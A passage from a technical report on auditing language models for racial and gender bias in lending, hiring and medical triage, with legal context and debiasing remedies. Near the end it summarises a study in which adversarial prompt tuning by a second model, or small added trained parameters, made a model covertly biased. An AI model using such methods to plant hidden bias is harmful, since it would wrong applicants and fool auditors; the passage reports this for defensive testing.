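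This control makes the earlier result harder to generalise, because Sonnet did respond to payer and the original swap may have been too weak to trigger that response. The effect could be larger at a hospital whose patient groups differ more sharply in insurance. The excess also favoured patients on Medicaid, so disproportionate reliance doesn't always hurt the poorer group.

### Comparing a model with lenders and repayments

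Wu and Xiao wrote the rule that decided who was at risk in their simulation. A lender doesn't have such a rule, but it can check whether borrowers repaid. Bowen, Stein and colleagues used repayment data to assess GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage recommendations in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, updated 2025).

One study built matched pairs from 1,000 real loan applications from 2022. Each application appeared with three different credit scores and with the applicant described as Black or White. GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than White applicants and recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher for them. In a wider test, all eight models recommended higher rates for Black applicants. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed its approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap to 0.14 points.

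The gaps were smaller when the prompt withheld race. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. In another test, the researchers placed each applicant in the city with the highest or lowest share of Black residents in the state. Interest rates were 0.06 points higher in the city with the higher share, and approvals did not differ significantly. City is a weak cue to race in much of the country, because in twelve states the two cities' shares differed by less than five percentage points.

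To judge whether such gaps reflected risk, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 approved loans to records with the borrowers' true credit scores and later payments. They counted a loan as delinquent if the borrower fell 30 days behind at any time up to September 2024. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to recommend an interest rate for each loan, first without the borrower's race and then with it.

The recommendations made without race were sensible. They correlated strongly with the risk premiums lenders had charged and predicted delinquency better than those premiums did. This advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for credit scores, which suggests that most of the model's skill came from having those scores in the prompt.

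The comparison by race was as follows:

| Outcome | Average difference for Black borrowers | After accounting for credit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rate premium charged by lenders | 0.15 points higher | Largely disappeared |
| Model's rate, race withheld | 0.30 points higher | 0.055 points, not significant |
| Model's rate, race stated | 0.68 points higher | Smaller but still significant |
| Delinquency | No significant difference | No significant difference |

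Withholding race worked well here, because the remaining gap in the model's rates came mainly from credit scores and other measures of risk, as it did for lenders. When the prompt stated the borrower's race, the model added a penalty that neither the lenders' pricing nor the repayment records supported. Bowen and colleagues conclude that the penalty would not maximise a lender's profit.

The evidence on delinquency is weaker than it looks. Finding no significant difference among 1,000 loans doesn't prove that the groups repaid equally well. The data also include only loans that a lender had approved, so they don't show how rejected applicants would have done. And the repayment test covered stated race, not names or cities, so it can't establish whether the 0.06-point penalty for living in a particular city was justified. To find out, a lender would need to test whether the city predicts delinquency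 after controlling for everything else in the file.

### Predicting an outcome and deciding one

Even when a proxy predicts an outcome, a lender may want the model to describe the pattern without acting on it. For example, an analyst may ask the model how often loans default in a district, but the model may not use the district when assessing applicants, so it has to keep the two tasks separate.

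*Fairness Through Difference Awareness* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) argued that fairness tests should separate contexts where group differences should matter from those where they should not, and used different questions for each. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, November 2026) asked both kinds of question about the same people.

Their benchmark has 697 scenarios in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each describes two people with identical qualifications, one identified as belonging to a historically privileged group and the other to a marginalised group. Descriptive questions are about who is likely to get the better outcome, and normative questions are about who should get it. The main score is the share of normative questions on which the model treats the two people equally, minus the same share for descriptive questions.

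Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave equal answers to 79% of the normative questions and about 24% of the descriptive ones, for a score of 0.55. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. In one hiring scenario, Opus predicted that the White candidate would get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but recommended the other candidate. GPT-5.5 treated the two candidates equally both times. Its overall score was −0.14, partly because some normative questions included instructions to pick one person, and without them the score rose to 0.02.

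A high score doesn't prove good judgement, because Bhargava and colleagues don't check whether the descriptive answers are accurate. A model that predicted discrimination everywhere could score well. Scores also depend on wording, and removing one word such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt changed one model's score by as much as 0.46. Equal treatment is itself a disputed goal, since some people think a decision-maker should favour the disadvantaged candidate when two are equally qualified.

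The benchmark doesn't test proxies, because its prompts state each person's identity. An auditor could adapt it to test a proxy such as a patient's insurer by asking a model how often patients with that insurer return to hospital, and then which patient to call first. A wrong answer to the first question would suggest an error about the evidence. If the model answers correctly but then uses the insurer in a way that isn't allowed, that would suggest a failure to separate prediction from decision.

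### American law in December 2026

American law has two main concepts of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others, either without a sufficient business reason or when a less harmful rule would work just as well. A disparate-impact claim doesn't require intent to discriminate.

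On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" from the regulation and stated that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, which notes that courts may not agree with the agency's reading.

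The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group are challenging the change in a lawsuit filed on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act. In *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expects the new rule to matter most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. State laws also continue to apply. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it. Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026) reports the association's argument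 that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race.

The text of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still provides for disparate-impact claims in employment. But a 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to remove the concept from their guidance, regulations and enforcement (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general responded to the federal changes by saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, employment and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

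In a disparate-treatment case, a matched pair can show that a field changed the decision, but not, by itself, that the lender treated the applicant worse because of race. A lender's choice to put the district's minority percentage in the prompt would be more direct evidence of that than a model's reaction to a postcode. How the doctrine applies to a model that infers race from an address is unsettled.

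A disparate-impact case requires data on outcomes for the lender's or employer's real applicants, which are often summarised with the four-fifths rule. Matched pairs can then help identify the field responsible for a difference in outcomes. An evidence reference is relevant to whether there is a business reason for using that field, and rerunning the model without the field can test for a less harmful alternative. But an audit can't determine how strong the business reason has to be.

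### European law and the AI Act

EU law has a concept similar to disparate impact, called *indirect discrimination*. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral criterion would put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage. The criterion is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A criterion's predictive value may therefore not be enough to justify it. If a lender could assess risk equally well from an applicant's payment history, it would struggle to argue that it needed to use postcodes.

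In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered a practice that varied by neighbourhood. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district but under two metres up elsewhere, citing tampering in the district. The court held that a shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma could complain of ethnic discrimination, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the practice was justified. So a lender can't assume that an address rule is safe from a discrimination claim just because it also affects residents outside the minority.

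An audit can help establish the disadvantage and test whether another criterion would predict equally well. A court must judge whether the aim is legitimate and whether the criterion is proportionate to it.

The EU's AI Act will add separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including checking their data for bias. Recruitment software and credit scoring are on the high-risk list, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The original 2024 list also includes emergency patient triage. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, changed the timetable. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the duties for listed uses such as these will now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates will apply from 2 August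 2028.

The Act doesn't set a maximum flip rate or group gap. It relies on technical standards for the details of how companies can comply. By late October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so auditors still have no harmonised European method for testing bias. Discrimination law already applies to hiring and lending decisions made with these systems, regardless of the Act's timetable.

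## Reducing the inconsistency

A lender whose model marks down applicants from district X can try several remedies. Removing the address is the simplest, and changing the instructions is nearly as easy. The lender can also add facts to the prompt, rewrite the record before the decision, or edit the model's internal activity. A remedy can shrink the gap between groups and still make the decisions worse, for example by rejecting everyone, so the lender also has to check the quality of the decisions.

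### Removing fields and passages

Redaction software usually finds phone numbers and email addresses by their pattern and uses a language tool to recognise names, but it can miss some of these details. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited software that suggests a reading order for CVs on a national platform for academic jobs. The software removed every email address but only 96.6% of surnames and 87.9% of phone numbers, and a middle initial could cause it to miss a name. An employer can find such failures by searching the redacted records for the original details.

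Names seem to have had little effect on this software. Swapping them changed a CV's score by about 0.6 points out of 100, close to the effect of changing a phone number.

The software keeps the names of universities because they help show whether a candidate suits the job. But in Karvonen and Marks' test without candidates' names, a college was enough to produce a racial gap. Deleting the college would remove that cue, but also real information about the candidate's training. An employer could instead replace the college with the facts the job requires, such as the subject and level of the degree.

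Prose is harder to redact. If a résumé mentions "treasurer of a Vietnamese community association", deleting the passage also deletes evidence that the applicant can keep accounts. Rewriting it as "treasurer of a community association" keeps the evidence, but someone has to do this for every résumé.

Cutting passages can also hurt the applicants it is meant to protect. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between a résumé with an additional section and the same résumé without it, the models chose the longer version about 59% to 63% of the time, whichever group the section suggested. An employer that cuts only the passages that reveal a minority background would leave those applicants with shorter résumés, so it should cut the section from everyone's. The redaction is incomplete if a model can still name the group afterwards or if the gap between matched pairs persists.

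### Telling the model not to discriminate

An instruction against bias adds only one sentence to a prompt. Tamkin and colleagues found in 2023 that such instructions worked well on short decision questions, and Karvonen and Marks found the same with their own short hiring prompt. But the gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer, and in the mortgage audit the same instruction could narrow the gap in one model and widen it in another.

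An instruction can also appear to work when it has broken the model. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented profiles of university and job applicants. They gave each profile Asian, Black, Latino and White names.

Nguyen and Tan's bias score is the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions on a profile, multiplied by 100 and averaged over all profiles. A profile scores 0 if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split two and two. Gemma's score of 13.54 in admissions means that between 27% and 31% of profiles got different decisions depending on the name. The table shows the results when Nguyen and Tan added instructions.

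| Instruction | Gemma's bias score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 0 |
| Don't discriminate | 19.60 | −25.2 |
| Don't discriminate, because it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | −13.4 |
| It is very important that race has no influence | 5.49 | −51.6 |
| We don't support affirmative action | 0.00 | −55.4 |

With the last instruction, Gemma was perfectly consistent because it rejected every applicant. Several instructions made Llama accept nearly everyone. Larger models may be less prone to this, but the approval rate is easy to check for any model. If the gap disappears and the approval rate changes a lot, the instruction has probably not made the model fair.

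Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions with a person's race and gender stated, then the same decisions with both removed. The log-odds of a yes differed by 3.85 on average between the two versions, enough to turn a 50% chance of a yes into 98%.

Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender moved its individual answers further from those it would have given without that information, increasing the distance to 4.64. Telling it to answer as it would have if it hadn't known them increased the distance to 9.24. Both instructions reduced the average differences between groups but did not eliminate them, so an audit that measured only those differences would have recorded an improvement.

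Some of that distance came from a general shift towards "yes", which can affect all groups alike but would still change who gets a loan. A lender can detect the shift by comparing the model's approvals under the instruction with its approvals on redacted versions of the same records.

### Asking for reasons

Asking a model to explain its reasons before it decides might make it give more weight to qualifications. This shrank the gaps in some of Karvonen and Marks' tests, but not when they told the models to be selective. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asking for a short rationale slightly increased the average difference between the best and worst groups, though the difference shrank for some models and grew for others.

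The bigger risk of asking a model for reasons is that a recruiter will trust a biased decision more because it comes with a sensible explanation. Those explanations rarely mention race or gender, so the employer can't tell from reading them whether asking for reasons has failed to reduce the inconsistency. To find out, the employer has to run matched pairs of applications with and without the request for reasons.

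### Supplying missing facts

A model that knows little about a case may fall back on what it associates with the person's group. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) tested whether giving the model more information prevents this. They asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, using 42 prompts and 40 names, and repeated each combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers.

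In one prompt, the user wanted to buy a bicycle from a named seller and asked how much to offer. The first version gave no details about the bicycle, the second gave the make, model and year, and the third added an estimated value of $500. With no details, GPT-4 suggested much lower offers to sellers with names common among Black people than to those with names common among White people. It also suggested lower offers to women than to men.

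The description reduced the gaps for bicycles and cars but created a racial gap for houses. GPT-4's explanations sometimes included the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding an estimated value, or *numeric anchor*, made the offers virtually identical for bicycles, cars and houses. Other anchors, such as a chess player's rating in a prediction of who would win a match, removed the gaps in most of the remaining scenarios.

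Later results suggest that numbers help most when they nearly determine the answer, as a $500 valuation does for an offer. The mortgage prompts that Agarwal and colleagues used also contained numbers, such as income and debt, but the model still had to decide how much each one mattered, and large gaps remained. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped relying on the proxies when the prompt included the scoring rule and its weights. A lender could put its own rule in the prompt, although a lender with a good rule may not need a language model to apply it.

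Anchors can themselves differ between groups. For job offers, Salinas and colleagues used the candidate's previous salary as the anchor and kept it the same for every name. If women in the real applicant pool earned less in their last jobs, the anchor would carry that difference into their offers. Matched pairs with equal anchors can't reveal this, so the employer also has to compare the anchors of its real applicants across groups.

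Adding a fact to the prompt that the model would otherwise infer doesn't guarantee consistency either. When Wong added to the prompt that the patient was in the United States, emergency referrals rose in every language, but the spread between languages grew from 30 percentage points to 57. A hospital that adds a location to its prompt should repeat the test in every language its patients use.

### Rewriting the record before the decision

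Some methods change the record instead of asking the model to disregard part of it. Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, proposed *out-of-context prompting*, which works as follows:

1. The model rewrites the record without any trace of the protected attribute.
2. The software picks a value of the attribute at random, such as "male" or "female", and the model writes it into the record.
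3. The model makes its decision on the new record.
4. The software repeats these steps several times and takes the majority answer.

Suppose a model must infer from a biography whether someone is a nurse or a surgeon. Before the model answers, a woman's biography is rewritten as either a man's or a woman's with equal probability, so her real gender should no longer affect the answer. Cotta and Maddison remove the original attribute before adding the new one in a separate step, because a model that does both at once may miss subtle references.

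The method aims for what they call *stratified invariance*:

P(*Ŷ*(*z*) = *y* | *S* = *s*) = P(*Ŷ*(*z*′) = *y* | *S* = *s*)

Here *Ŷ*(*z*) is the answer a person would get with attribute *z*, and *S* is a fact on which people should match, such as their true occupation. Among people with the same *S*, each answer must be equally likely whatever their attribute. This is a weaker requirement than giving both versions of a record the same answer. Each version goes through its own random rewriting, so the group gap could disappear while the two versions of a record still get different answers.

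Cotta and Maddison tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on nine combinations of task and attribute. Their method reduced bias compared with an ordinary prompt in 23 of the 27 cases, while the best alternative prompt did so in 14. They estimated each bias from only 200 examples, so a small improvement in a single case could be due to chance. Accuracy, measured by F1, fell by no more than 0.05 on average and by 0.10 in the worst case.

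Three repetitions take at least nine model calls per record. The method also depends on the model removing every trace of the attribute, which a lender can check by testing whether the attribute can still be recovered after the first step. A lender that has withheld race may not want software that writes a random race into the file.

Later work on related ideas has had mixed results. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested a different prompt based on causal reasoning, in a task where models had to identify which person a sentence referred to. The bias measure fell by 36% to 41% in three models, so most of the bias remained. Accuracy improved or stayed about the same in two of them but fell from 92.8% to 77.1% in the third.

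Christian and Mazor used a simpler approach without the random attribute. A model sends a redacted version of the question to a fresh copy of itself, which has never seen the original, and reads the copy's answer. When the researchers supplied answers to correctly redacted questions, both models usually adopted them, and neither showed significant bias for or against any group.

The models were less reliable when they had to manage the process themselves. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender, it consulted a copy of itself in only 24% of cases, and a third of the questions it sent still contained gendered pronouns. Redacting within the same conversation also worked poorly. It left answers 7.25 log-odds from the blind answers, almost twice the distance with no remedy, perhaps because the model could still see the original. A deployer can avoid these problems by having separate software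 redact every record and send only the redacted version to the model. This adds cost and delay, and the software will still miss any proxies it doesn't recognise.

A developer can try to train a model to have the same consistency, though most employers and lenders can't retrain the models they use. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a method that equalises the expected rewards for answers to matched prompts. Its dataset contains about 2,500 pairs, each with a label for whether demographic information should affect a correct response, so that training doesn't erase justified differences.

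### Affine concept editing

With access to a model's weights, a deployer can edit its activations while it runs. Karvonen and Marks used *affine concept editing*, which moves every applicant to the same neutral point along a direction that represents race or gender. For race, it works like this at each layer:

1. Run the model on prompts about White people and on prompts about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
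2. Subtract *r*₂ from *r*₁ and divide each number in the result by its usual variation, *σ*, so that a few very variable numbers don't dominate. Scale the result to length one to get the direction *u*.
3. Calculate each average's *projection* on *u*, which is how far it lies along that direction. The midpoint between the two projections is the neutral value *b*.
4. When the model processes a real application, change every activation *v* to *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*, where *v*·*u* is its projection.

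Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the group averages are (8, 5) and (2, 1), and the usual variation is 2 for the first number and 1 for the second. The difference is (6, 4), which becomes (3, 4) after dividing by the variation and (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length one. The projections of the averages are:

- 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.8
- 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

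The midpoint *b* is 5.4. Now suppose one résumé gives the activation (7, 6) with a college that suggests a White candidate, and (4, 2) with one that suggests a Black candidate. Their projections are 9.0 and 4.0. The edit moves the first back by 3.6 and the second forward by 1.4:

- (7, 6) − 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.84, 3.12)
- (4, 2) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.84, 3.12)

The two versions are now identical, so the later calculations give the same result for both. The edit removes the whole difference only because the versions differed only along *u*. If the second college had given (5, 2), the edit would have moved it to (5.48, 2.64), and some of the difference would have remained. The edit also removes any useful information that lies along *u*.

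A simpler method sets the projection to zero. In this example, zero lies outside the range between the two groups' projections, so the model would receive an activation unlike those of either group. In Karvonen and Marks' early tests, zeroing damaged the Gemma 3 models so severely that they couldn't give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks computed the directions for their edit from Tamkin and colleagues' invented decision questions, then tested the edit on real résumés with an employer's details in the prompt. After the edit, the gaps in four open models were typically under one percentage point and always below 2.5. Without it, the average racial gap reached 11.6 points in one model. The edit also worked in the college test.

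After the edit, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had shown little bias, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether an edited model still picks the better candidate. Employers that use a closed model through an online service also can't make the edit.

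### Whether an edit works on other prompts

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a similar idea. They used training to find a 500-dimensional part of Gemma's activations, rather than a single direction, that reproduced the effect of changing an applicant's name. They then replaced that part of each applicant's activation with the average across races. This cut Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, with only small changes in acceptance rates. It reduced Llama's bias by 32% in admissions but didn't work in hiring.

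The edit learned from admissions also reduced Gemma's bias in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list instead of sentences, the edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The bias score also fell, from 9.50 to 3.11, so the score alone would have made the edit look successful. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging Gemma's entire activation at that layer worked about as well as averaging only the part meant to represent race.

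Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and chose their invented prompts partly to test whether their edit would transfer. It did, but the studies differ in too many ways to show why. Karvonen and Marks used models several times larger and edited every layer and every token, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token of the prompt. *DSO* (2025) also found that existing ways of steering activations struggled to equalise outcomes between groups. It uses reinforcement learning to find a better edit and lets the user choose how much capability to give up for fairness. Deployers should assume an edit works only on the prompts it has been tested with.

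### Retesting after a remedy or an update

A lender can use the same procedure to test any of these remedies:

1. *Keep the same matched pairs.* Using new applicants would mix the effect of the remedy with differences between the applicants. Set some pairs aside until the end, in case the remedy works only on the cases used to develop it.
2. *Use the real prompt.* Include the redaction step, the company text, the selection rule and the answer format.
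3. *Run comparisons in both orders.* Measure the noise floor again too, because a remedy that rewrites records can make decisions less stable.
4. *Check accuracy.* Include cases with a known right answer, such as past loans with repayment records or pairs of résumés in which one candidate is clearly better qualified.
5. *Repeat the test after every change to the model or the prompt.*

Suppose the lender tries two remedies on 1,000 pairs and gets these results:

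| | Before | With an instruction | With the address removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Noise floor | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| Group gap | 3 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Approval rate | 54.5% | 4% | 54% |
| Picks the safer of two applicants | 80% | 55% | 79% |

The instruction produces the lowest flip rate, but only because it makes the model reject almost everyone. Removing the address works better because it closes the gap and barely reduces accuracy. The remaining flips are no more frequent than expected by chance.

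The accuracy check can mislead if the test cases are too easy. Mohammadi and colleagues had a language model write 300 CVs at four levels of quality and found that it had written longer CVs for stronger candidates. Sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best CVs at the top. When they gave every CV the same length limit, counting mentions of the academic venues named in the job advertisement separated the levels almost perfectly. A remedy could badly damage a model's judgement without lowering its score on such a test. Trying a crude rule such as length on the test cases first will show whether they are too easy.

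The results apply only to the version of the model and the prompt that the lender tested. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a Black or White name, and found no gap in approvals. The model's activations still distinguished the two sets of names, and adding that difference back at certain layers reversed almost all the decisions in some tests. The added difference was 5 to 40 times its average size, so these tests don't show that a name alone could have such an effect.

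Their other tests are closer to what might happen in use. A second language model produced a significant bias against Black names by repeatedly adjusting the prompt, without any request for biased decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann also made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters added to one layer, leaving its original 12 billion or so unchanged. In Karvonen and Marks' tests, adding an employer's details was enough to produce a gap in the same model's decisions.

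A lender should therefore repeat the test when it rewrites an instruction, adds a field, changes its redaction software or fine-tunes the model. If it uses a model through an online service, it should ask for a fixed version and for notice before the provider replaces it. If the provider can't offer that, the lender can run a subset of the pairs every week or month and repeat the full test if the results change by more than the noise floor.
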